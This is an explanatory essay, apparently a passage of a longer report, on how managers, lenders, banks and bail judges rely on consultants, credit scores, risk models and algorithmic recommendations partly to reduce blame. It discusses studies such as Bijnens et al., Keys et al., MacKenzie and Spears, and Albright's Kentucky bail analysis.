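Pension funds may give an unfairly bad impression of consultants, because beating the stock market is so difficult. In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) looked at ordinary companies instead. Belgian firms must report their sales to one another for value-added tax, and the researchers used these records from 2002 to 2023 to find the clients of ten large strategy consultancies. They followed 296 companies from four years before a sharp rise in spending on consultants to four years after it. The companies spent an average of about €600,000 in the first year, or 3% of their wage bill, and most had stopped buying such advice a year later.

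The researchers compared each group of clients with a weighted mix of similar companies that had never hired these consultancies. Labour productivity (value added per worker) was 3.6% higher on average over the five years from the start of the consulting. Average wages were 2.7% higher, and the workers' share of income did not fall. Less productive companies gained more than others, as one would expect if consultants were teaching them better methods. Profitability did not clearly change.

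These results support the view that clients buy useful knowledge, but the companies chose when to hire consultants. A new chief executive, for example, might hire consultants and also make improvements that would have happened without them. The researchers selected comparison companies whose earlier trends matched those of the clients, so the match cannot show whether the two groups were otherwise alike. They acknowledge that their estimates probably mix the effect of consulting with differences in which companies hire consultants. Wages may also have risen partly because the companies' workforces changed. The study leaves out financial institutions, the government and mostly state-owned companies, where protection from blame may matter most.

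Higher productivity doesn't rule out the legitimacy explanation either. A manager may know that a factory needs reorganizing but be unable to persuade the board until a consultancy agrees. The consultants then raise productivity without telling the manager anything new. In a survey that accompanied the study, 64% of 70 academics agreed that consultants mainly help managers carry out difficult decisions they already wanted to make. So did 52% of 37 current or former consultants, who had little reason to say so if it were untrue. One of them said that clients use consultants to sell their conclusions "more convincingly to stakeholders". The survey had no question about blame. A direct test of the legitimacy explanation would require a record of what managers intended before the consultants arrived, which tax data don't contain.

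### Advice that is both useful and protective

Bijnens and colleagues' results are compatible with a desire for protection from blame, because the same consultant can improve a decision and reduce the manager's blame if it fails. Suppose that a manager is right 80% of the time, a consultant is right 85% of the time, and following the consultant halves the blame for a failure (λ = 0.5). If L is the manager's loss from a failure on their own judgment, their expected loss is 0.2L when they decide alone and 0.075L when they follow the consultant. Fewer failures account for 0.05L of the reduction, and lighter blame for the remaining failures accounts for 0.075L. The company's decisions improve, but the manager benefits more from the protection than from the improvement.

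The manager's motive starts to matter if the advice gets worse. In the earlier calculation, the manager is still safer following a consultant whose accuracy has fallen to 70%, although the company would do better without the advice. Similarly, managers could adopt an AI system because it is better than they are and keep using it after that stops being true. Evidence that an adviser is useful on average therefore doesn't show that clients would drop a bad one.

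In experiments, researchers can vary whether an adviser is available to take the blame. *How managers' risk perceptions affect their willingness to blame advisors as scapegoats* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 175 managers from German-speaking countries made an investment decision. Having a potential scapegoat made them use advice more in an economic boom but less in an economic crisis. The paper attributes the difference to how managers perceived risk.

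This is only partly what the blame explanation predicts. Protection should be worth more when failure is more likely, so one might have expected scapegoats to be most popular in a crisis. Perhaps managers in a crisis doubt that anyone will accept the excuse, or care more about getting the decision right. The experiment suggests that the chance to blame an adviser affects how managers use advice, but that they don't always seek a scapegoat when they are afraid. It took place online, where nobody's career was at stake. Members of the same research group later ran an experiment that included AI advisers.

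### When the law rewards taking advice

The law sometimes makes reliance on an adviser a defence for managers, and it can also make advice compulsory. Jenkinson and colleagues note that UK pension trustees must "obtain and consider the written advice" of someone they reasonably believe to be qualified. The rule does not require trustees to follow the advice. Trustees who invest without getting advice break the rule even if their investments do well. If they get advice and then lose money, they can at least show that they complied.

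American company directors have a similar reason to buy fairness opinions. A fairness opinion is a letter in which an adviser, usually an investment bank, states that the price in a merger or takeover is financially fair to the shareholders. These letters became much more common after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a case about the sale of Trans Union. Its directors had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute presentation by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. The price was nearly 50% above the market price of the shares, but the directors had seen no valuation study and had not read the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves.

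The court also said that the law did not require a fairness opinion. But Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, provided that the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe them to be competent. A fairness opinion from a bank was therefore an obvious way to avoid being held liable as Trans Union's directors were. The judgment made it riskier for directors to decide without advice, so they could have more reason to seek it even if it was no more accurate than before.

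It is less clear how much fairness opinions improve decisions. A wide range of prices can count as fair, and the bank that writes the letter often earns much of its fee only if the deal goes through. The bank does at least have to value the company, which might stop a terrible deal. Fear of personal liability can't be the only reason boards buy fairness opinions, because they kept buying them after Delaware allowed companies in 1986 to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. Boards may also want to reassure shareholders, or to avoid being the only board without an opinion.

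### What a consultant offers that software may not

An AI system could match a consultant's analysis and still give a manager less protection against blame, partly because of reputation. A board that knows a consultancy's name may accept its advice as a reasonable basis for a decision. AI companies are well known too, but a board may not know whether their systems are good at choosing staff or valuing a business.

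A consultant is also a person whom the client can blame. Consultants can defend their advice before the board, and the client can dismiss them if the advice fails. In Andonov and colleagues' data, pension funds hired a new general consultant 187 times, and 181 of those hires replaced a previous one. Cancelling a software subscription is less likely than dismissing a consultant to satisfy people who want somebody to answer for a failure. Delaware's protection for directors also refers to advice from a "person", so a company might have to rely on the firm that supplied or used the AI rather than on the AI itself.

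The contract may matter as well. Clients can sue consultants for negligent advice, though many consultancies cap their liability. Suppliers of standard software commonly disclaim responsibility for decisions customers make with it. An AI company could accept more liability, presumably for a higher price.

Managers may not have to choose between consultants and AI, because consultants can use AI themselves. A board might then receive an analysis that an AI system largely produced, with a consultancy's name on the report and a partner at the meeting to defend it. AI could therefore have a large influence on the decision even if nobody yet accepted "the AI recommended it" as an excuse.

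## Credit scores, ratings and standard risk models

Lenders have relied on credit scores for decades, and a loan officer who follows one seldom has to explain why, even though a score can't be fired as a consultant can. The officer is safe from blame largely because other lenders use the same score. The history of credit scores and banks' risk models helps explain how relying on a shared number protects people from blame, and what happens when the number is wrong.

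### Why officials turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt quantification when outsiders distrust their discretion. Officials who face hostile legislators, rival agencies or the courts often can't ask people to trust their judgment, as a confident profession can, so they bind themselves to rules that leave little room for personal opinion. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," Porter wrote. He associated this distaste for subjective judgment with democracy and distrust, and thought Americans had cultivated it more than anyone else.

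One of Theodore Porter's main examples in *Trust in Numbers* is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to show Congress that the benefits of its dams and flood defences exceeded their costs. When opponents attacked its estimates, the Corps made its methods more explicit. According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), people still fought over what to count as a benefit, and the assessments changed with political pressure. The review also contrasts teachers, who opposed standardized tests but could not stop them, with doctors, who kept their discretion over diagnosis. But even doctors had to accept objective measures for evaluating drugs, because regulators were strong enough to insist.

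If Porter is right, AI should spread faster among officials whom outsiders distrust, such as caseworkers and loan officers, than among surgeons, even if surgeons would benefit more from it. But distrust explains why an official wants a rule, not why the official wants the same rule as everyone else.

### Why a shared mistake costs less

John Maynard Keynes wrote of professional investors in his *General Theory* (1936) that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) explains why this might be true even if everyone is rational.

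In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody knows which. Two managers make the same kind of decision one after the other, each with some private information. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusion because, as Moreno de Barreda writes in *Reputational Herding*, they "observe a piece of the same truth". The others observe only noise. Some of what determines success is unpredictable, so able managers can all be wrong together.

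Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose half of all managers are able. There are two options, and able managers' information points to the right one 80% of the time, always to the same option for all of them. For everyone else, the information is no better than a coin toss. An employer sees both managers' choices and how things turned out, and assumes that each manager followed their own information. The employer began by thinking that the second manager had a 50% chance of being able. Afterwards the chance is:

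| Second manager's choice | First manager chose the same | First manager chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

In this example, two able managers never disagree. If two managers do disagree, at least one of them is not able, and the failure suggests it is the one who failed. A shared failure is much weaker evidence against either manager, because two able managers can also fail together through bad luck. It lowers the second manager's reputation by 4 points, compared with 37 for failing alone, so the share of blame retained, λ, is about 0.1.

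If the second manager's information contradicts the first manager's choice, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and each option is equally likely to be right. Choosing differently from the first manager would then leave the second with an average reputation of 33%. Copying would leave it at 50%, even if the employer knows that second managers always copy, because the employer can't learn anything about a manager from a choice that everyone would make. So the second manager copies, and the organization doesn't benefit from their information. If these reputations stayed the same, a manager would have to be about 92% sure of being right before choosing differently was better for their reputation than copying.

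Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, corrected one of its claims by showing that managers in the model may herd even if able managers' information is no more alike than anyone else's. A manager who wants to look able tries to make the right choice, and a colleague's choice is evidence of what that is. Without that similarity in information, however, a shared failure would harm the second manager as much as a lone one. Shared failure does less harm only if people believe that able managers tend to make the same mistakes.

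A standard decision aid can take the first manager's place. If employers believe that competent managers use a certain AI system, a manager who makes a mistake by following it looks unlucky, while one who fails after ignoring it looks incompetent. This works even if the system is no more accurate than the manager, as long as competent people use it. An obviously bad system would probably struggle to become standard in this way.

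### From loan officers to scores

American loan officers once decided who got a loan, and they might consider an applicant's character as well as income. Lenders had practical reasons to change this. In Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, the historian Josh Lauer explains that demand for credit surged after the Second World War and that vetting each application individually took too long. When credit bureaus computerized their records in the 1960s and 1970s, the computers had little memory, so the bureaus kept facts such as how many credit cards a person had and dropped impressions of how responsible the person seemed. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) calls scoring a cost-saving technology.

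The law gave lenders another reason to use scoring systems. When Congress extended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to cover discrimination by age, it let lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system did not count old age against anyone. A White House file on the bill, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1976), contrasts this with using such information in a "biased, unscientific, and arbitrary manner".

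Regulation B, which implements the act, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. Its developers must base it on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, design it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes, and use accepted statistical methods. The lender must revalidate it from time to time. The regulation calls all other methods "judgmental" and restricts the use of age in them more tightly. As BankersOnline points out, the definition exists to govern the use of age, so lenders don't need to meet it merely to use a score.

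Still, a scoring system that passed the required tests gave lenders something to show an examiner, and a loan officer's intuition has no equivalent tests to pass. Lenders could also buy a qualifying system from somebody else, although they had to validate it on their own customers once they had enough data. Before a 2026 amendment, the CFPB (the US consumer finance regulator) stated in its official commentary that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid problems of unequal treatment. It warned that such problems could arise where lenders combined a score with individual discretion. A lender who made exceptions to the score therefore had more to explain than one who made none, much like the judge who overrides an algorithm in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

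The protection was incomplete, because applicants could challenge even a neutral scoring factor if it disproportionately excluded a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a new rule removed this "effects test" from Regulation B on July 21, 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* (2026) says the test had been there since 1977 and argues that removing it breaks with fifty years of consistent authority. The change makes a score easier to defend without making it more accurate.

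### How 620 became a cut-off

Mortgage lenders adopted scores later than credit card companies did. Many mortgage lenders sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that package mortgages for investors. These companies used to control loan quality with thick rulebooks. Poon (2009) reports in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* that lenders interpreted the rules differently, so one lender's A− loan looked like another's B. Brokers, who earned commissions on completed loans, assembled the applicants' credit reports and could "fix" entries by hand. The two companies added more rules to stop this until, according to one of Poon's interviewees, nobody who followed them exactly could have made a loan.

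In July 1995, Freddie Mac told lenders to use the FICO score, which credit bureaus calculate from a person's borrowing record using Fair Isaac's formulas. Freddie Mac could have built its own measure from the raw data. Poon could not establish exactly why it chose a commercial score, but she is confident that it wanted credit information that brokers could not alter. Fannie Mae followed within months. Industry insiders told Poon that Fannie Mae had little choice, because lenders were sending it the loans that Freddie Mac had rejected.

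A FICO score could protect lenders from blame even though its formula was secret, partly because the person who wanted the loan approved could not change the number. A manager using an AI system, however, may be able to rephrase a question until the system gives the desired answer, and superiors who realize this may not accept that answer as an excuse.

Freddie Mac's letter divided applicants into three groups. Those with scores above 660 needed only a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Both companies still bought loans to people with scores below 620. But their underwriting software was more likely to approve an applicant with 620 than an otherwise similar one with 619, whose file it would refer to a human underwriter. The underwriter could still approve the loan, but justifying it took time because it required more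 documents and perhaps an interview.

Some later cut-offs are firmer. The Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer, requires a score of at least 580 for its standard loan with a 3.5% down payment. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) report that most lenders rely heavily on government programmes and often accept only as much risk as the programmes' eligibility rules allow.

### The dispute over screening

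In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) argued that lenders checked applicants with credit scores just above 620 less carefully because they could more easily sell those loans and pass on the risk. They studied more than a million US home loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold to investors. Among loans with little documentation, there were more than twice as many just above 620 as just below it. Borrowers with a score of 620 should be very slightly safer than those with 619, but the loans just above 620 defaulted within two years more often than those just below it. The difference was 10–25% of the average default rate, which was 5%.

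Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that default rates jumped at 620 but reject this explanation. Data on sold loans alone can't show whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above the line or just made more loans, so Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans the lenders had kept. Among loans made between 2003 and 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%, while the share of loans sold fell by only 0.6 points. The same thing happened at 660. Bubb and Kaufman concluded that lenders checked less above these scores because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them they could.

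A lender could have good reason to investigate only applicants below a cutoff score, even for loans it meant to keep. In Bubb and Kaufman's model, investigating an applicant has a fixed cost c, as a fraction of the loan, and exposes a future defaulter with probability s. If applicants with a certain score repay with probability x, investigating one of them prevents a loss with probability (1 − x)s, so it is worthwhile only if x is below 1 − c/s. If c is 0.02 and s is 0.4, the cutoff is a 95% chance of repayment. Just below the cutoff, about 5 in 100 applicants would default, investigation catches 2 of them, and 3 of the 98 who get loans default. Just above it, the lender investigates nobody and about 5 in 100 default. The default rate therefore jumps from about 3% to 5% at the cutoff, although the applicants on either side are almost identical and the lender has made no mistake.

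In reply, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, added data on loans that banks had kept and found that the ease of selling did affect screening for subprime loans (those to riskier borrowers) with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman object to singling out these loans, because how many documents a lender asks for is itself part of screening. Bubb and Kaufman also found that the jumps persisted in 2008 and 2009, when the private market for selling such loans had closed. Their account of where the cut-off came from is more convincing, but it does not prove that selling loans never made lenders careless.

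Lenders looked less closely at applicants whose scores met a cutoff set by others. Keys and colleagues argue that they did so because somebody else would bear the loss, while Bubb and Kaufman argue that they were following instructions. Neither study shows that loan officers approved people they privately distrusted, which a defensive decision would require.

Bhide (2017) argues that screening borrowers by formula made it possible to sell so many loans. A buyer who sees the same score as the lender has less reason to fear that the lender knows something worse about the borrower. A loan officer's private knowledge might improve the decision, but it makes the loan harder to sell.

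### Were the scores better than the officers?

Credit scores did help predict default. Fannie Mae found that borrowers with scores of 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of the defaults. According to a Freddie Mac study that Poon cites, borrowers below 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as those above 660. But these figures don't show that scores predicted default better than loan officers, who could see much of the same credit history.

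*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared Freddie Mac's software, which used credit scores among other things, with human underwriters. The software predicted default more accurately and allowed lenders to approve more applicants. The researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which sold the software, but independent research also found benefits from scoring. *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) estimated that a large car-loan company earned about $1,000 more per loan after it adopted scoring. Differences in profit between dealerships also shrank, as one would expect if scores had replaced local judgment of uneven quality.

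In the early 1990s, developers in the mortgage industry also trained AI systems to reproduce the decisions of human underwriters. Poon reports that these systems were fast and consistent, but that statistical models that predicted default directly had displaced them by the middle of the decade. If lenders had wanted only a consistent procedure to cite in defense of their decisions, the earlier systems would have been enough.

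Accuracy and defensibility were therefore both reasons to use scores, and it is usually impossible to tell which mattered more. Fannie Mae's treatment of FICO scores in 2000 comes close to separating the two. While politicians were complaining that FICO's formula was secret, Fannie Mae replaced the score in its own risk calculation with the underlying credit data, but it still required lenders to submit a FICO score with each loan. Poon infers that investors needed the score to compare Fannie Mae's loans with other companies', so Fannie Mae could not easily sell loans without it, even though it could predict default without it.

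### A model that its users doubted

Banks kept using the Gaussian copula to value collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) even though many of its users thought it was a bad model. CDOs are securities that pay investors from a pool of loans or bonds. A bank divides each CDO into tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the highest loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. The value of the highest tranche therefore depends heavily on whether borrowers default together.

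A copula is a mathematical way to combine separate probabilities into a joint one. In the Gaussian version, each borrower in effect draws a number from a bell curve and defaults if it is too low. The modeller sets the cut-off to match that borrower's chance of default, and sets a correlation between the draws because a recession would lower them all. In a large pool where each borrower has a 5% chance of default, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the chance that more than a fifth of the pool will default from about 0.4% to about 4%. The model's best-known weakness, which Shah and Steinhardt explain in *Independence Assumptions (Part 2)*, is that even if ordinary ups and downs are correlated, it treats one extreme event as almost no sign that another will accompany it, which is untrue of real housing markets.

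MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them with quants, the specialists who build risk models. Five quants gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula before the financial crisis, and four were critical. Three of those four had helped to develop it. One called it "fundamentally flawed". Until about 2005, quants could say that there was nothing better. Better models then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched.

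Pay was a large part of the reason. A CDO deal might last ten years, and traders wanted the bank to count the expected profit on the first day to raise that year's bonus. After the collapse of Enron, which had counted such profits freely, auditors became stricter. They wanted observable inputs to the calculation and evidence that the bank had hedged the deal, or offset its risk with other trades. Nobody can observe the correlation between future defaults, but traders could run the Gaussian copula backwards from market prices to find the correlation those prices implied. Auditors accepted this as an observation, partly because the model was the market standard. Risk controllers also used the standard model to decide whether a trade was hedged, so a trader with a better model might appear reckless.

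A service called Totem reinforced this by sending banks a set of imaginary CDOs to price each month and telling them how their answers compared with everyone else's. Accountants were happy with a bank whose prices were close to the average. Because the test measured agreement, the easiest way to pass was to use the same model as the other banks, with similar inputs.

Fear of blame does not explain all of this. Traders from different banks needed a common language for discussing complicated deals. Because other people priced with the Gaussian copula, it was a good guide to the next day's prices, even if it was a poor guide to defaults. J.P. Morgan, whose quants had developed the standard version, adopted it internally only a year later, because everyone else had. A quant with a better model might have lost money for years before being proved right. A bank could therefore have judged the copula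 a worse description of the world but better for business, so using it was less clearly defensive than choosing a worse job applicant. The auditors are the closest parallel to the superiors of a manager who uses AI, because they could not judge the model for themselves and so asked whether it was standard.

### Ratings written into rules

Law and contracts have made the use of some credit ratings compulsory. MacKenzie and Spears note that regulations or their own organizations' rules barred many investment managers from buying anything rated below "investment grade", or limited how much they could buy. A poor rating therefore restricted these managers whatever they thought of the security, and if a highly rated security failed, they could point first to its rating. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations,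 but private funds can still write them into their mandates.

Investors came to rely on ratings so heavily that they did little analysis of their own. In 2009, MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed CDOs of mortgage-backed securities which correlation model the firm had used. The person stared blankly, because the firm had not used one.

### Errors that arrive together

One loan officer's bad judgment does limited damage, since a good applicant whom one lender rejects can try another. Suppose that ten lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject about one good applicant in ten million. If they base their decisions on the same score, all ten will reject one in five. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a lender that checks only its own error rate won't notice the difference.

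In 2001 the rating agency Standard & Poor's introduced a system that assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by subprime mortgages, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry. On such assumptions, a bank could pool mediocre mortgage securities into a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) and obtain the top AAA rating for most of it. Some firms used software to find the highest-yielding pool that would still earn the rating, which in practice meant finding risks the rating had missed. House prices then fell across the United States and the securities failed together. Citigroup lost $34 billion on CDOs of this kind, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. MacKenzie and Spears argue that the ratings helped to cause the clustering of defaults that the rating system had treated as unlikely, because so many people built products to satisfy them.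 It would not have been worth building products on that scale to exploit one analyst's private opinion.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on a question with four options would coincide only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also reports that AI judges favour models that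 resemble themselves, which could make one AI a less reliable check on another.

Today's models make far fewer mistakes on such questions than the models in these studies did, and a rare enough error may do little harm even if everyone makes it at once. But a manager who gets the same answer from two AI systems can make a decision look better supported without necessarily having much more evidence for it. An economy would be safer if some lenders and employers kept deciding in their own way, since their results could expose a mistake in the common system. Under Scharfstein and Stein's assumptions, few managers will volunteer to do this, because a manager who is wrong alone loses far more reputation than one who is wrong along with many others.

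## Bail judges who follow a risk score's recommendation

The history of credit scores can't show whether people rely on scores for accuracy or for protection from blame, but a 2011 change in Kentucky's bail law offers better evidence. Organizations usually introduce a prediction of how likely an outcome is together with a recommendation about what to do. Kentucky's judges already had predictions about defendants when the state added recommendations, so if they then decided differently, better information about defendants is unlikely to be the reason.

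### The score and the law

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. Judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man who could not pay his $7,500 bail in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. By law, judges must set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe.

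In Kentucky, a court officer interviewed each defendant, calculated a risk score and described the case to a judge by telephone, usually within a day. The judge decided in a few minutes. The score came from twelve yes-or-no questions, with up to 5 points counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a misdemeanour record (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no settled local address (2) had 13 points, and a felony record would have added one more. Officers told judges the level but not the number, so a defendant with 13 points sounded safer than one with 14, though their scores were nearly the same.

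In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, and it did not change how officers calculated the score. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

### Why the recommendation might matter

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models a judge who worries about reputation. If a released defendant commits a crime or misses a court date, everyone can see the mistake, but a needless detention goes unnoticed. Jailing people still has some downside for the judge, but a release that goes wrong is much worse.

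Let p be the probability of such misconduct if the judge asks for no money, and C_m the judge's cost if it happens. Let d be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and C_d the judge's cost of that. The judge releases the defendant without money bail if

p ≤ d·C_d / C_m

With invented values of d = 0.5, C_d = 1 and C_m = 10, the judge releases defendants without requiring payment only if their risk is 5% or less. If following a recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, retained blame, λ, is 0.5, so C_m falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 10%. The judge now also releases defendants with a risk between 5% and 10% without requiring payment, even though the judge's estimates of their risk haven't changed.

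Judges already had access to the risk levels, so the new law should have changed nothing if recommendations affect judges only by informing them. If recommendations reduce blame, judges should have released a larger share of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and the same share of high-risk defendants as before.

The Kentucky case also helps to show whether judges face less blame for following advice or more blame for rejecting it. An extra penalty for failed overrides, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, should have had little effect there, because a judge who required money bail against the recommendation would hardly ever be proved wrong. A rise in releases would therefore suggest that judges faced less blame for following the recommendation (λ below 1), unless they found overriding it burdensome in itself.

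### What the judges did

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. Among its other changes, the roughly 150-page law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences.

About 90% of cases qualified for a recommendation of release without money bail, but before the law judges had released only 32% of defendants that way. After the law, the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from its starting level of 31%. The estimated rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13, while the rate for high-risk defendants changed little.

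This figure probably overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Doing so had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing the risk level for the first time. Albright addresses this problem in two ways.

One approach is to look at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Even before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to release a defendant just below the line than one just above it, partly because of the label and partly because more of those above it had felony records. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. This 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the release rate for defendants with a score of 14, which was 16%.

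Albright estimated how often judges had used the labels before the law by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the recommendation's effect at the line between moderate and high risk was between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in releases without money bail among cases near that line.

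Albright also looks at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no points on the risk score. A judge could tell that they were low-risk without hearing the label, yet releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This result is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the 80% estimate, for which Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

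However, the 15-point increase raised the rate from 31% to only 46%, so judges still rejected the state's advice in more than half of the cases it covered. A judge who has reason to fear a bad release will often prefer money bail if following the recommendation removes only part of the blame.

### Was it protection from blame?

Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected or received. In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) wrote that recommendations provide "reputational cover", and the 2025 version describes the results as consistent with reduced liability. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". This last wording fits the evidence best, because the results are hard to explain by new information about defendants' risk, but protection from blame is only one of the remaining explanations.

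Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of duty, because they thought elected lawmakers were entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. If so, the result is weak evidence about AI, since a software company's recommendation doesn't have a legislature's authority. This motive is hard to separate from avoiding blame, because a judge could also point to the legislature if a release went wrong. McKay quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame may go to the legislature that established the recommendation.

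Having to give a reason may also have discouraged overrides. Saying "flight risk" takes a second, but a judge who had been setting money bail out of habit may not have had a reason to give. Or the recommendation may have served as an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little. Both explanations fit the rise among obviously low-risk defendants at least as well as fear of blame does, since judges had relatively little to fear from releasing them.

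Albright's anecdotes about liability suggest, but don't establish, that following a lenient recommendation protects judges from blame. Judges in New York City reportedly said that they released people only because the law forced them to, but they were describing a legal obligation rather than advice. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. This is evidence that officials can be penalized for going against a cautious assessment, but not that they are protected when they follow a lenient one.

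Judges who follow risk scores to protect themselves from blame should follow them more closely when an election is near. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. So public scrutiny affects these decisions, but a judge worried about re-election has a reason to detain more high-risk defendants with or without an algorithm. A better test of protection from blame would be whether, before an election, judges also become more likely to follow recommendations to release defendants.

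### The effect faded

Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar who studied the Kentucky reform before Albright did, found that its effect did not last. According to The Intercept (2020), releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016 as judges went "back to their prior ways," in Stevenson's words.

The blame explanation doesn't easily account for this decline. A recommendation that protected judges in 2011 should have protected them just as well in 2016, if it was still in force. Perhaps judges found that it protected them less than they had hoped, or perhaps they had followed it only while court administrators were paying attention. Kentucky also stopped using that version of the score in the middle of 2013, so the decline may have had more than one cause. Albright's data end at that point, so they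 can't show how long the recommendation's own effect lasted.

In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that risk assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people the states locked up. This is compatible with Albright's findings, which concern the terms of release rather than the number of people in jail. Some defendants who went home without paying would otherwise have paid for their release. Stevenson and Doleac also found that some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others, so if protection from blame motivates judges, it apparently motivates some more than others.

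### Are the overrides any good?

Whether it matters that judges follow a score partly out of fear depends on what they would do otherwise. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received two risk scores and a recommendation for each defendant. The release rate dropped sharply where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The score shown to the judge changed there too, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation as Albright's design does. But judges often overrode the recommendations, for both low- and high-risk defendants.

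Judges may override an algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people, and such overrides don't measure their skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate from lenient judges' results what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people.

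By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to make good use of information it lacked, and in a survey they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

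The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright suggests it could also reflect fear of public scrutiny. Either way, an organization would benefit from discouraging such overrides.

In this city, pressure to follow the algorithm would improve most judges' decisions. Like a general rule against overriding, it would also suppress overrides by the judges who can correct the algorithm's mistakes. The findings neither support nor refute the fear that judges will follow a bad algorithm to protect themselves, because this algorithm was better than most of its users. To test it, researchers would need a case in which the official recommendation was clearly worse than what the judges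 would have decided on their own.

### Citing the score when it helps

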